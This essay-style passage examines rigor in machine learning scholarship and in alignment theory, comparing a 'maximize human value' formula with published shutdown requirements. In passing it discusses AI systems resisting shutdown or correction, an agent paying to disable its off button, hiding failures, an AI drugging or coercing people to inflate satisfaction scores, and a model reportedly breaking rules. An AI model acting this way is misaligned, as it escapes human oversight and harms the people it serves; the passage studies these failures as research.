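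In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) judge whether the mathematics in machine learning papers, including their own, clarifies or only looks rigorous. An experienced colleague told Lipton early in his PhD that a paper needed more equations because reviewers find them convincing. Steinhardt admits that one of his papers discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with the algorithm it proposed. Their best-known example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It includes a theorem about convex problems, which are shaped like a single bowl, but the paper is mainly about non-convex problems. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. The theorem had never been the main reason to use Adam, which had performed well in experiments.

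Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize an equation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for assuming that intelligence and optimization power can each be expressed as a single number. A spoof paper, *From Zero to Hero* (2023), offers a tool that complicates equations to impress reviewers.

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes more serious cases that have emerged since. In 2022, a paper won a prize at a leading conference for claiming that a way of condensing training data also protected privacy. Critics showed that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the result, and that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative. In another case, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how much a model's answers change when it gives only the best of *n* attempts. They presented it as exact, but it was a loose upper bound. Others had already used it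 to study what happens when a model is trained too hard to satisfy a learned measure of quality. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct calculation changed those results.

They add that the largest machine learning conferences have no official way to correct such papers. One of them, NeurIPS, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, up about tenfold in less than a decade. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026), which draws on about 2.8 million papers, argues that abstracts are becoming harder to understand while reviewers have less time for each submission.

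*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers are beginning to explain important measurable properties of how networks learn. But *Position* (Jeffares and Van Der Schaar, 2025) finds little evidence that many of the puzzles theorists try to explain appear in real applications.

Proof checkers can prevent errors like the one in the Adam paper, but they can't check whether a theorem is relevant. KIT's *ML DIGEST* (2026) describes CausalForge, a system of AI agents that writes computer-checked proofs about cause and effect. The system separately audits whether each formal theorem matches the informal claim it is meant to support.

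### Who corrects a mistaken definition

Three years after OAE1 appeared, its critics published an attack and a replacement. Definitions for future AI systems may take longer to correct. Rogaway expects most first attempts at a complicated definition to contain poor choices or errors, and thinks definitions are best judged in retrospect. Cryptographers can usually wait, because people can replace a bad cipher. If the first real test of a shutdown criterion is an AI that nobody can switch off, researchers may have no chance to revise the criterion.

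In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi compared the field to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists test predictions against the world, and engineers build things, see how they fail and try again. Neither method works directly on AI systems that don't exist. Researchers can study today's systems, but they then need an argument that future ones will be similar. Shimi concluded that the field needs every method of gaining knowledge it can find, and that researchers should state which one they are using. He found three in theoretical computer science:

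| Method | In computer science | In alignment | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that exceptions are rare | The simplex algorithm is very slow on some inputs, but small random changes make them fast | In certain settings, most variants of any goal give an AI reason to gain power | Training may favor the rare goals that don't |
| Compare two problems | If the easier one is impossible, so is the harder one | If it is hard to specify fixed human values, it is at least as hard to specify changing ones | Changing values may be easier to satisfy, for example if people come to like what they get |
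| Rule out a type of argument | Some proof methods can't settle whether P equals NP | An AI may understand what people want without caring, so competence alone doesn't make it safe | A different argument for safety may succeed |

Alignment researchers can examine a definition without experiments, as cryptographers do. Rogaway writes that cryptographers' definitional work rarely involves any observation, and Hoang and colleagues found OAE1's faults by reasoning about it rather than by observing attacks. But they still relied on experience. They knew from BEAST that attackers can control part of a message, and from Netflix what streaming requires. Nobody has similar experience with AI systems far more capable than today's.

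Another reply is that Shimi's description is partly out of date. Evaluators can now watch capable AI agents break rules, as Mythos 5 did, and ask whether a proposed definition classifies those cases sensibly. AI models can also find errors in the mathematics, as one did when it disproved the Alignment Research Center's conjecture. Researchers still lack feedback on failures that appear only when a system is capable enough to hide them or resist correction, and many alignment criteria mainly concern such failures.

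Researchers could make up for some of this by looking for mistakes in a definition before anyone builds on it. For example, they could offer prizes for describing a system that meets a proposed criterion but plainly fails at its purpose.

### Two alignment criteria compared

Suppose someone proposes that an AI should maximize expected human value, and writes this as

best policy = arg max over π of E[*V*(*h*)]

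Here *h* is everything that happens, and *V*(*h*) is how good it is for humanity. The formula resembles AIXI's, but AIXI receives its rewards as inputs, whereas nobody has explained how to calculate *V*.

A formula that defines an optimal agent as one that maximizes *V*(*h*), where *h* is the agent's history, rules out no policy until someone specifies *V*. Any fixed policy, even one that always does nothing, is optimal if *V*(*h*) is 1 when the agent follows that policy throughout *h* and 0 if it ever deviates.

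The proposer might reply that *V* means what is really good for people, not any function a critic invents. The criterion then rules out some policies, but the formula doesn't help anyone work out which. If the proposer instead defined *V* exactly, perhaps as how satisfied people say they are, the criterion would pass the second test but fail the fourth, because an AI could drug people or force them to give high scores.

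The table compares this with the five requirements for safe shutdown that Soares and colleagues wrote.

| Question | "Maximize expected human value" | Five requirements for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Does it rule anything out? | No, unless someone defines *V* | Yes, including agents that would pay to disable the button |
| Could someone write the program? | No | Mostly, given an exact utility function and a model of the world, but the list doesn't specify how much work to sacrifice to keep helpers stoppable |
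| Is the hard part still there? | Only inside *V* | Yes, because the agent still has a goal it can't pursue once it is off |
| Would a system that met it do what people wanted? | Nobody can tell | Only partly, since it could do harm before anyone pressed the button |
| Has it led to results? | Not without a definition of *V* | Yes, including flaws in utility indifference and several new designs |
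| Do separate definitions agree? | No, people disagree about what *V* should be | Not yet, though Thornley and Nayebi both found a conflict between patience and safe shutdown |

The shutdown requirements do better largely because they are much less ambitious. They don't define a good outcome, but researchers can learn from their failures what to work on next. The formula for human value gives no such guidance, because every difficulty is inside *V*.
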